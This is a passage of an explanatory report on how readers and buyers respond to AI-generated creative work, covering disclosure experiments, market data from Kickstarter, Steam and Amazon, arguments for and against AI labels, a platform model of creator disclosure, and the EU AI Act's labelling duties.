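Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested whether people rate writing lower when they learn that AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports their 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. All the samples were written with ChatGPT. People who learned of the AI's involvement rated them 6.2 per cent lower on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news page from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration,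 but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and they leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people each read one of two very short stories, both written by the AI system Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 when the story carried a human author's name, 4.52 when it carried Claude's and 4.37 when no author was named. These differences could be due to chance. But the gap between the human and AI labels is about 4 per cent, close to what Raj and his colleagues found, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it does not rule out a small penalty. Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 of their original 300 participants, who could not correctly identify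 the author information they had been shown just before reading, and shoppers may notice even less.

A label may also affect whether people believe the news they read. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. They rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the others did, and were slightly less interested in the policy. They supported the policy just as much, and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

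The penalty was roughly 0.08 points among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 among the others. The survey took place in mid-2024, when only 58 per cent of people in Britain had heard of ChatGPT, so some of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity. Readers may also want to know whether software wrote the news because they care about accuracy, which is a quality of the article itself, without having any preference about how it was made.

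Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people trust somebody less if he admits to using AI. This held in all 13 of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a summary from their university, reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less if he had used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less after they disclosed AI use. Saying that the AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it did not help. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

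Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a feeling that using AI for the task is not quite legitimate. Their experiments do not show how much people would pay for the work, and a client who trusts a designer less could still like the poster.

### What people pay

Abel and Johnson measured both ratings and willingness to pay. Their participants read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written to represent the work of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the participants that GPT-4 wrote it and let the others believe that Brown did. They stopped the story as its hero, a professor, began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. They then asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A randomly drawn price determined whether readers got the ending and what they paid,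 so they had no reason to understate their interest.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely ratings vary). But the two groups offered average payments that differed by only 0.2 cents, and their typing times were nearly the same. Readers who said they valued human writing more rated the AI-labelled story much lower, but even they offered about as much for it as for the other story.

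The rating and payment results are less contradictory than they seem. In the whole sample, a reader whose rating was one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a rating gap of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a payment gap of about 1.3 cents. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 2 cents, so the experiment rules out a large drop in payment but not the small one that the ratings predict. Participants were also halfway through the story, so unlike someone choosing a book in a shop, they may have wanted to know what happened regardless of who had written it.

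Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market in computer games, with 1,025 participants in three studies. The designers were 296 members of the public and 180 people with jobs in creative industries, including game developers and graphic artists. Each started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by typing instructions to an AI coding agent. They could try the result and send new instructions, for three rounds in all. For the competing games, another AI system wrote the instructions in a single message, with no chance to test or revise the result, and the same coding agent carried them out.

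Buyers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. As in the story experiment, the price was random, and buyers paid it only if it was below their maximum. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by other participants. In a later study, they offered more for the professionals' games than for the amateurs', but less than for the AI's.

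Conlon and Schwardmann tested for a process preference by telling only some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. If buyers valued human design in itself, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who were told. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who were not told and 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference well within the range of chance.

On average, the uninformed buyers could not tell the AI games from the human-designed ones. They put the chance that a person had designed the game at 59.3 per cent for AI games and 58.2 per cent for human-designed ones. The informed buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 92.8 per cent of games. Telling some of them that their payment would go to the human designer made no detectable difference, although many of Abel and Johnson's readers had said they cared about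 writers' livelihoods.

However, the "human" games were not wholly human work. An amateur typed about 60 words of instructions per game, and the AI agent wrote the code. Buyers read on the label that the designer had "worked with an AI", so they were choosing between a person directing an AI and an AI working alone. Somebody who objects to all machine-made games might mark down both kinds equally, and the comparison would not detect her objection. Abel and Johnson did test belief in wholly human authorship and found no clear difference in payment, but they measured payment only for the second half of one story.

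The game experiment could also have missed a modest preference. The significance level reported for the 0.8-cent difference implies a margin of error of about 6 cents. Some coffee shoppers accepted an 8 per cent price rise for fair trade. A similar premium on a 37-cent game would be about 3 cents, too little for this experiment to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann are also unsure how far their result extends to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books, and they note that buyers might care more if they knew the producer.

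### Kickstarter, Steam and Amazon

Sales data suggest a much larger penalty but are harder to interpret. In August 2023 Kickstarter, where people pledge money to unfinished projects, began requiring creators to disclose whether and how they had used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after. Relative to other projects, AI-related ones raised 39.8 per cent less money after the change and attracted 23.9 per cent fewer backers.

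Wang and Liang could not observe who had used AI before the rule, so they counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term from a long list that included "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 5,300 projects met this test over the two years, but only 1,220 disclosed AI use, so most of the AI-related projects in the second year probably carried no disclosure. Many may have been gadgets or apps that contained AI rather than works made with it. AI-related projects and other projects had followed similar trends before the rule, which supports Wang and Liang's interpretation, but backers may have tired of AI products around the time the rule took effect.

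Steam, a large online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024, according to fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*. Ross Burton analysed 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, and 17.9 per cent of them disclosed AI use. Burton compared games with similar publishers, developers and genres, and found that those with a disclosure had about 53 per cent fewer reviews. Review counts are a rough guide to sales. The gap was larger for more accomplished developers, and there was no gap for low-quality games.

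Burton calculates that a hidden factor could explain away the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22 per cent. A small budget might do both, since a developer who cannot afford an artist probably cannot afford much advertising.

Amazon's sales show that a gap of this size can arise without any label. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of titles but 12.1 per cent of sales around their launch, while those with no detected AI text made up 62.9 per cent of titles and 71.7 per cent of sales. The first group therefore sold about 47 per cent fewer copies per title than the second. Unlike Burton's figure, this one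 is not adjusted for differences between authors, but it is still a reason not to attribute all of Steam's gap to disclosure.

Readers still bought many of these books. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text made up about 20 per cent of sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023. The highest-earning one took in $643,000. These sales do not show that readers were indifferent to who wrote the books.

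### Choosing without knowing

When nobody says who made a work, people guess, and their guesses depend partly on whether they like it. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones a person had made and then which was their favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had judged the origin of their favourite. Of these people, 76.6 per cent thought a person had made it, but other respondents thought so of the same pictures only 54.6 per cent of the time. The effect was about as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones.

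Respondents also rated AI art from 1, the most negative opinion, to 5, the most positive.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Share of those who believed it human-made | Chose an AI-made favourite and believed it human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

People who disliked AI art were less likely to choose an AI picture as their favourite, but those who did were more likely to think a person had made it. As a result, the share of people whose favourite was an AI picture they believed to be human work was between 33.5 and 40.8 per cent in every group. The share would probably be lower for ordinary AI pictures, because the blogger had left out those with obvious defects.

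Somebody in the most negative group who bought such a picture might still have got what she wanted. The survey asked for opinions of AI art "on an artistic level", so her low score may mean that she thinks AI pictures are ugly, in which case learning the truth might improve her opinion of AI art. But if she objects to machine-made pictures as such, learning the truth might spoil her favourite, and she has failed to get what she wanted, much like the deceived buyer who pays for a careful unit and gets a cheap one.

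Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people like a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point readers gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think the author was human, and this held for AI-written poems too. Because the ratings came before the guesses, it is more plausible that liking comes first, but readers may have been forming suspicions while they rated.

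Readers also seem to blame machines for bad writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Only 4.4 per cent raised a suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews, and below 6 per cent in every other category. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow or formulaic writing.

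So readers may fail to suspect a good machine-written book and wrongly suspect a dull one by a person. Star ratings do little to correct these mistakes. The most suspected book in Dibia's sample averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

### Why a label lowers ratings

A reader who rates a work lower when it is labelled as machine-made may dislike how it was made, wrongly expect it to be worse, or distrust the seller. Each explanation has different implications for labelling.

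Suppose a machine-written novel costs 6. A reader who thinks a person wrote it values it at 10 and buys it. If she learns from a label that a machine wrote it, she values it at only 5 and doesn't buy it. Whether the label has helped her depends on why she values the book less.

| Why she will pay only 5 | What the novel is worth to her | Effect of the label on her |
|---|---|---|
| She minds that a machine wrote it | 5 | Saves her 1 |
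| She wrongly expects it to be dull | 10 | Costs her 4 |
| She rightly thinks half of such sellers supply worthless files | 0 or 10, equally likely | Saves her 1 on average |
| She wrongly thinks so | 10 | Costs her 4 |

The author loses a sale in every case. If the reader minds machine authorship, the lost sale is not a reason to oppose the label, because she would have paid for something she did not want. But if she rejects the book because she is mistaken about it, the label harms both her and the author.

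The rating experiments give some support to the idea that people simply prefer human work, because participants who could read the text still rated it lower when told about the AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that disclosure lowered ratings by making the text seem less authentic. "Authentic" partly describes where something came from, so a reader who calls a machine's story less authentic may not have misjudged its quality. Showing that the story is good doesn't refute a preference for human authorship. That preference may still be too weak to matter in a market. Participants didn't have to spend money to rate the text, and neither payment experiment detected a preference for human work.

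There is also good evidence that people draw conclusions from a label. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the same short story had taken about 148 minutes to write if they saw a human name, but 6 minutes if they saw Claude's. The longer they thought it had taken, the more they tended to enjoy it. Those who saw Claude's name were right that the AI had worked quickly. If readers made a mistake, it was to treat time spent as a sign of quality. But some people may value the effort itself, which would not be a mistake.

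Other beliefs about AI work changed once people saw more of it. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateur designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. As soon as they read the AI's plan, they predicted its game would win.

False expectations could also explain why the penalties differ so much between settings. Buyers of games had tried them before naming a price, so they had little need to guess what the games were like, and the label made no detectable difference. If they had objected to machine authorship itself, the label should still have lowered the prices they named. Kickstarter backers pledge money before they can try anything, and the estimated penalty there was large. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the Kickstarter figures may reflect much besides the disclosure.

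If false expectations are the main problem, a free chapter or trial period would help buyers more than a label alone. But low expectations may be accurate on average. Novels with a lot of AI text sold less on Amazon even though readers had not been told about it, so a reader who expects little of labelled novels could be right about most of them but wrong about a particular one. A label would then be a rough guide to quality, though a sample would be a better one.

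Distrust of the seller probably matters most where buyers pay in advance. In Wang and Liang's experiments, people were less willing to pledge money when a disclosure described heavier AI use, because they doubted the creator's competence. Specific and personal explanations made them more willing, while very enthusiastic ones made them less willing because they suspected "AI washing", or deceptive claims about AI. Someone who objected only to the use of AI would have less reason to care about the tone of the disclosure.

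A short compulsory label such as "made with AI" would leave such buyers to assume the worst. They would learn more from a statement of what the AI did and what the creator did, especially if someone else had checked it. Kickstarter backers also need to know whether the creator can deliver, which they could judge better from a record of finished projects than from any statement about AI.

Distrust also affects whether sellers disclose. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose some trust by admitting to AI use and more by being found out. Suppose a seller would lose 2 units of goodwill by admitting it and 5 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less goodwill on average if the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. If a compulsory label were poorly enforced, mainly honest sellers would use it, and buyers would trust them less than the sellers who kept quiet.

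Publishers could learn more about readers' motives by offering refunds. A bookshop might tell buyers that it will reveal at the end of each novel whether a person or a machine wrote it, and refund anyone who minds. A reader who enjoyed the book but still wanted a refund would be unlikely to be worried about its quality or feel tricked by the shop. She might just want a free book, so the shop would have to compare how often readers ask for refunds after learning that a machine wrote their novel with how often they ask after learning that a person did.

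## How far does the case for food labels fit machine-generated content?

The main reasons for labeling eggs from caged hens also apply to machine-written novels. Some buyers dislike the cheaper production method, and they cannot detect it by eating the egg or, often, by reading the book. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor (2025) applies Kysar's idea of process preferences to art and entertainment, and argues that buyers should be able to find out when a machine did the creative work.

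### Reasons to care and reasons to hide

In June 2023, soon after Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* came out, its director revealed that AI had generated the images in the opening credits. Some viewers thought it unethical for a wealthy studio to use AI this way when Hollywood's writers and actors feared for their jobs. Others found the images lazy and without artistic merit. Marvel replied that AI was one tool among many and had not replaced any artist.

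Noti-Victor finds both an ethical and an aesthetic preference in complaints like these. The ethical preference concerns people losing work to machines and resembles fair-trade shoppers' concern for growers. The aesthetic preference is for authenticity and has no close parallel in food, since people rarely buy food to learn what the producer was thinking. He quotes the novelist Jay Caspian Kang, who says that people read books "to see the self in another self". Such readers are paying partly for the person behind the book. Fans can also be attached to a particular singer, whose voice a machine can now imitate.

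He calls the evidence for these preferences strong, though it is stronger for what people say and how they rate a work than for what they will pay. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on how many buyers care. He sees art as a dialogue between people that helps them define themselves, feel empathy and take part in politics. If readers cannot know whether a person made a work, he thinks, art becomes mere entertainment. He does not object to AI works, only to hiding their origin. This gives a reason to label novels even if most readers are indifferent, but it rests on a view of art that someone who just wants a thriller for a long flight may not share.

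Copyright gives publishers a further reason to hide AI use. American copyright protects only human authorship, so a publisher who admits that a machine wrote a novel may be unable to stop other people from copying it. A farmer faces no such risk, because admitting that hens are kept in cages doesn't affect who owns the eggs. The Copyright Office tells applicants to declare AI-generated material and has begun to list these declarations in a searchable public register. In 2023 it decided that the AI-made images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* had no protection, though the book as a whole could have thin protection as a compilation.

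This supports the premise that sellers will not reveal the method unprompted, because a publisher would have a motive to stay silent even if no reader minded the use of AI. Noti-Victor would use copyright law against those who hide it. Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, a court can stop an owner who claims too much from enforcing copyright even in the parts that a person wrote. That threat would probably worry a studio with a valuable series more than someone who publishes a new AI novel every few days.

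### The ghostwriter

Publishers have long sold ghostwritten books, and American law does not require them to name the ghostwriter. If readers have no right to know that another person wrote a footballer's memoirs, it is not obvious why they should have a right to know that a machine wrote them.

Noti-Victor thinks ghostwriting differs from hidden AI authorship, because many consumers prefer human work and regard hidden AI authorship as deceptive, and because author and reader should at least both be human. A ghostwriter is also paid, which answers much of the worry about livelihoods. Bajohr, in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, describes a "standard expectation" that a human wrote any unknown text. A ghostwritten memoir meets this expectation even though the cover names the wrong person, but a machine-written one misleads readers about both the name and whether a person wrote it.

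The law's tolerance of ghostwriting doesn't prove that ghostwriting is harmless. Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* observes that people who love celebrity memoirs rarely look for the ghostwriter, but they may not know that there is one. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who thinks a ghostwriter's name "should be on the cover" and an anonymous client who feels "guilty and ashamed" about using one. Someone who wants to treat ghostwriting and machine-generated text alike could demand credit for ghostwriters instead of exempting machine-generated text from disclosure.

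The difference also depends on the book. Suppose the footballer talks about his career for thirty hours, and either a ghostwriter or an AI system turns the recordings into a memoir that he checks line by line. Readers who want his memories get them either way. But a novel contains no such memories, so a reader who wants contact with another mind may get none if a machine wrote the book.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, one with 30 people and one with 96. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they refrained from publicly declaring that an AI had written it.

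Hidden AI use deceives readers only while they expect a human author, and that expectation may not last. Bajohr expects it to give way to doubt about whether a machine wrote any given text. Quillette (2026) reports the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that hardly anyone will care before long. It also describes a widely read essay that the detection program Pangram rated 96 per cent AI-written, although no commenter seemed to notice.

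If Cowen is right, labels will lose their purpose because buyers will no longer care. But readers could stop assuming a person wrote a book and still wish one had. They would be like the undeceived buyers in the earlier example, who cannot find the good they want. A rule against deceptive silence would do little for them, and they would need a way to recognise human work.

### Fisher's case for labelling

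The philosopher Sarah Fisher, in *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), argues that social media platforms should make users label synthetic content, meaning any text, image, sound or video that generative AI produces. Her main argument is that unlabelled synthetic content can give people false beliefs. People trust what looks like a photograph more than a drawing because a camera records what is in front of it. An AI image can look as realistic as a photograph but depict something that never happened. With a label, viewers would know when to withhold belief.

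For text, she relies more on the fact that people and machines go wrong in different ways. A person who misleads usually has a motive that readers can look for. A language model may invent a plausible citation with no intention to deceive, so readers need to check different things. She admits that few people yet know what to check, but expects them to learn. She also thinks the case needs regular review as the technology improves.

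This argument does not assume that anyone prefers human work. Someone who mistakes a fake video of a person abusing a cat for a real one has a false belief about the world, whatever her tastes. A label on the video is therefore more like a list of ingredients than a cage-free stamp. The argument gives little reason to label a novel, which readers do not take as a report of real events. Fisher accepts that, in principle, an obviously impossible scene needs no label on these grounds, but she suspects a rule covering only plausible content would be unworkable.

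Another of Fisher's arguments comes closer to process preferences. She asks readers to imagine discovering that AI had produced Picasso's *Guernica* or Jane Austen's *Emma*. She thinks this would change, and probably diminish, their appreciation, because part of appreciating art is appreciating the artist's thought and effort. Strictly, this is a claim about how people ought to value art, not what they happen to like. On her view, readers who admire a machine's imaginative labour are making a mistake even if they enjoy the book and never learn that a machine wrote it. Fisher calls this argument "weak", since appreciating art in the wrong way is less harmful than many other effects of speech, and "limited", since most online content is not art.

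Her other arguments concern public debate. If bots post hundreds of messages in favour of proportional representation, they deceive readers about who is speaking, and readers may think that more people want it than do. Large amounts of text from systems that do not follow the norm of sincerity might also make people stop expecting sincerity from anyone, though she concedes that this is speculative. That would harm everybody, including people with no opinion about AI.

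Fisher sees no case for labelling a chatbot's words when someone copies them into a post and adopts them as their own, because the words become part of that person's expression. Applied to books, this exception could cover Coral Hart, who reportedly wrote 370 novels with AI, if she stands behind every one. The best reply is that people can make an opinion their own by endorsing it, but cannot acquire a novelist's skill by endorsing a novel. The case for labelling novels therefore depends on the argument about art, which Fisher considers the weakest part of her theory.

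### If nearly every work involves AI

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, objected to AI tags in games shops in November 2025. According to PocketGamer.biz, he thinks they are pointless because nearly every new game will soon use AI. If every game carries the same tag, players cannot use it to choose between them. They may also learn to ignore it, as people ignore warnings they see everywhere, and then miss the few cases in which a game used AI in a way they would mind.

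Sweeney's prediction is well on its way to coming true. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community count of 63,600 games on Steam, Valve's shop, in which the share of new releases with an AI disclosure rose from 1.7 per cent in January 2024 to 49.9 per cent in October 2026.

For now, this rise has made the label more informative. By the standard measure of information, a yes-or-no label is most informative when half of all goods carry it. It then provides one bit, compared with about 0.12 bits when 1.7 per cent carry it and 0.08 when 99 per cent do. Even at 99 per cent, a player who wants a game made without AI could find one by looking for a missing label, but 99 developers would have to label their games for her to identify the one made without AI.

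The cost rule from the food debate applies here. Suppose 95 of 100 games use AI and disclosing it costs 0.1 per game. Compulsory labels would cost 9.5, so certifying the other five games would be cheaper if each certificate cost less than 1.9. If AI use becomes nearly universal, that is therefore a reason to label the human-made games instead, and a reason to give up labels only if nobody can check a human-made certificate at a reasonable price.

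Other people in the industry have replied to Sweeney more directly. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that the composer Joris de Man thinks players have a right to know, and that the developer Mike Bithell calls arguing for less-informed customers "a wild stance". GamesRadar+'s *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures, Epic CEO Tim Sweeney says game stores should drop the tag* raises the question of why so many people want to hide AI use if it is so normal.

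In June 2026 Sweeney said that disclosure makes success "much, much, much harder" for a developer, according to VGC's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam*. But a label from which players learned nothing should not reduce a developer's sales much. He could answer that players misread the label now and will later find it meaningless, but then better information might correct the misreading. He also accepts AI tags for art exhibitions, where visitors want to know about authorship. Games contain art too, and he has not explained why a player's interest in who made that art should count for less.

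Steam's rule is also narrower than he suggests. In its documentation, Valve asks developers about AI-generated content that players consume, including artwork, sound, narrative and translation. It clarified in January 2026 that tools that make developers more efficient, such as coding assistants, are not its main concern. So even if every studio used AI to write code, not every game would need a disclosure.

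### Applying organic's 95 per cent to a novel

Valve's rule still leaves hard cases, because AI involvement comes in degrees. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, reports a survey in which 88.4 per cent of games workers supported disclosure but nearly half disagreed with Valve about what should trigger it. Organic food also comes in degrees, so regulators set a threshold of 95 per cent by weight. A publisher could try setting a similar threshold by word count.

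Suppose a novelist writes a book in Portuguese without using AI. Her American publisher uses an AI system to translate it into 100,000 English words. A human translator rewrites 30,000 of them, and an editing program then changes 6,000 of the words he wrote. A person wrote 24 per cent of the final English words, so the book falls far short of the 95 per cent threshold, even though the novelist invented every character and scene. If the rule counted scenes instead, the book would score 100 per cent, and readers would not learn that a machine chose most of the words.

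| How the novel was written | Words from a person | Human-made at 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| In Portuguese by a person, with the translation described above | 24% | No |
| In English by a person, with a program changing 8 words in 100 | 92% | No |
| By a person, except for a short last chapter by a machine | 96% | Yes |
| By a machine, with a person then rewording every sentence | 100% | Yes |

Few readers who care about human authorship would rank these books in this order. Using a program to correct commas and repeated words can disqualify a book, but using one to write the ending does not. The machine-drafted novel gets a perfect score because the person has typed over all the machine's text.

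A biscuit avoids these problems because its ingredients can be measured in the same unit, and organic flour remains organic when the baker mixes it with sugar. An inspector can also compare the amount of organic flour a baker bought with the amount of organic biscuits she sold. The plot and prose of a novel can't be measured in the same unit, and each revision replaces earlier work.

Noti-Victor would ask instead whether the AI produced something at "the creative heart of the work" or merely assisted. He points out that copyright law already draws a similar line. His test handles most of the cases in the table better. The copy-edited novel would be human work, while the reworded machine draft would probably count as AI-authored. The translation is harder to classify. Many readers of a thriller would place its creative heart in the plot, but readers of a lyrical novel might place it in the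 sentences, and the machine wrote most of the English ones.

Buyers also care about different parts of the process. A reader who wants to know the novelist's mind may not object to machine translation, while one who worries about translators' livelihoods will object mainly to that. A single threshold would serve neither reader well, but both could use a statement that the novelist wrote the book, a machine translated it and a named person revised the translation. Publishers often credit translators already. Someone would still have to decide which uses are too minor to list, but a wrong decision about a spelling checker would matter less if it no longer changed how the whole book was labeled.

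### When the label hurts good work

Sweeney's later objection is about fairness. In GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's AI disclosure is "unfair to developers" who make good games with AI*, he complains of "guilt by association". A developer who used AI with great care gets the same label as someone who generated a game in an afternoon.

The label does lead buyers to judge good games made with AI by the bad ones. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports that games using AI account for 60 to 90 per cent of the growth in monthly releases, and that almost none of them make money. Suppose every game costs 3, and a player who doesn't mind AI values good games at 8 and bad ones at 1. Two of ten labelled games are good, as are five of ten unlabelled ones. On average, a labelled game is worth 2.4 to her, less than its price, and an unlabelled one 4.5, so she buys only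 unlabelled games. She gains more this way than by choosing at random from all twenty, but the makers of the two good labelled games lose her as a customer because other developers' labelled games are bad.

This problem is more serious for creative works than for eggs. Eggs from caged hens are all much alike, so a shopper who avoids them misses little. Games and novels vary widely in quality however they are made, and a buyer who uses the label as a shortcut may miss one she would have loved. Reviews and free trials can reduce that loss. 3DM's *Steam研究显示：含AI的游戏销量将暴降40%-60%！* (2026) reports that, among Steam games with at least 100 reviews, those with AI averaged 84.6 per cent positive reviews and those without averaged 88.3 per cent. The small gap suggests that many labelled games please their players, although people who hate AI will mostly have avoided these games and left no review.

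But it isn't unfair to a developer to lose a player who objects to AI itself, however good the game is.

Sweeney also argues that developers have no real choice. He expects AI to let some teams make the same game four times as efficiently, and thinks those who avoid it will go out of business. A cage-free farmer faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since her method costs more. If players who want human work will not pay the extra cost, the market will not supply it, with or without a label. But that doesn't justify keeping the method from those who would pay. (Epic has an interest in the matter. It runs a rival game store and is building AI tools into its Unreal Engine, which it supplies to developers.)

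### A model of creators who can hide

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) examines when a platform such as YouTube would profit from making creators disclose AI use. In its model, the platform first decides whether to require disclosure and, if so, how to punish creators who hide their AI use. Creators then choose whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Finally, viewers respond to the content and any label on it.

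Suppose a human-made video earns 1 in revenue and costs 0.5 to make, and the platform takes 30 per cent of the revenue. The creator keeps 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. An AI-made video has quality *v* and costs a fraction *δ* as much to make. Viewers who know that AI made it value it at only *f* × *v*. Across creators, *f* is spread evenly from 0, where the audience hates AI, to 1, where the audience doesn't mind it.

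Without a disclosure rule, the platform's software recognises and labels 60 per cent of AI videos. Viewers take the rest for human work and value them at *v*. A creator who uses AI therefore expects to earn

0.7 × (0.6*fv* + 0.4*v*) − 0.5*δ*.

With the rule, a creator who admits to using AI earns

0.7 × *fv* − 0.5*δ*.

If she hides it and the software catches her, viewers trust her less and value the video at only 80 per cent of *fv*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. She then expects

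0.7 × [0.6(0.8*fv* − *p*) + 0.4*v*] − 0.5*δ*.

For example, a creator whose audience has *f* = 0.5 might be able to make AI videos that have a quality of 1.2 and cost half as much to make. Without the rule, she expects to earn about 0.34 by using AI, so she uses it. With the rule and a penalty of 0.24, she would earn 0.17 by admitting it and about 0.19 by hiding it. Both are less than the 0.2 she can earn without AI, so she makes the video herself.

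Across all creators, the rule reduces AI use from 77 per cent to 46 per cent, and everyone who still uses AI discloses it. The platform gains because it shares in creators' revenue but not in the money they save by using AI. Before the rule, creators whose audiences dislike AI used it to save money even though it reduced revenue, and the rule gives them a reason to stop.

The platform does not always gain. The table gives its income per 100 creators, assuming that it sets whatever penalty suits it best.

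| Quality of AI work (human = 1) | Cost of AI work (human = 100%) | Income without the rule | Income with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 42.0 | 39.2 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| 1.2 | 5% | 25.2 | 24.7 |

A platform gains from requiring creators to disclose AI use only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both intermediate. When AI work is poor, nobody uses it, so the rule makes no difference. When it is twice as good as human work, every creator uses it anyway, and more labelling only lowers viewers' opinion of it. If AI saves little money, it mostly attracts creators whose audiences don't mind it much, so there is little misuse to discourage. If it is almost free, most creators keep using it even when they have to disclose it. Wu and colleagues find that, as AI improves, a platform with a disclosure rule does best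 to move from strict penalties to moderate ones and then to none, or straight to none if AI saves enough money.

Creators lose even when the platform gains. In the second row of the table, their total profit falls by 6.0 per 100 creators, from 35.1 to 29.1, while the platform gains only 0.7. Their losses may be larger than this, because the model assumes that a wrongly flagged creator can clear her name without losing anything. A novelist accused in this way may lose his publisher before anyone has established how he worked.

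### The platform's profit and the viewers' welfare

Wu and colleagues calculate what the platform and the creators earn, but not what viewers gain. Viewers' gains depend on why they value AI work less. If they object to the use of AI itself, they are like the deceived buyer, and an undisclosed AI video is worth only *fv* to them. If they wrongly expect AI work to be bad, the video is worth *v* to them whether or not they know about the AI. In the next table, AI work still costs half as much as human work, and the figures are again per 100 creators.

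| | Platform's income | Value to viewers who mind the method | Value to viewers who misjudge AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI quality 1.2, no rule | 28.2 | 79.5 | 115.5 |
| AI quality 1.2, rule | 28.9 | 96.4 | 109.3 |
| AI quality 2, no rule | 42.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 |
| AI quality 2, rule with a penalty that stops all hiding | 36.5 | 121.8 | 167.9 |

At a quality of 1.2, the platform gains slightly from the rule whichever kind of viewer it has. Viewers who mind how content is made gain much more, while those who misjudge AI work lose because creators make less of it. A platform that introduces such a rule might therefore help or harm its viewers.

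When AI work is twice as good as human work, the platform prefers to have no disclosure rule, and if it had one it would set the penalty at zero. Viewers who mind how the work was made would gain 21.8 from a strictly enforced rule in this case, compared with 16.9 when AI work is only slightly better. A platform left to choose would therefore drop disclosure in the case where these viewers would gain more from it.

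## Who labels AI content now, and can the labels be trusted?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required labels on some machine-generated content, whether or not platforms would profit from them. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems in their work, must tell the audience that content is machine-generated, but only for certain kinds of content.

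### The two duties

The marking duty covers text, images, sound and video. The wording in force, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires marks to be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.

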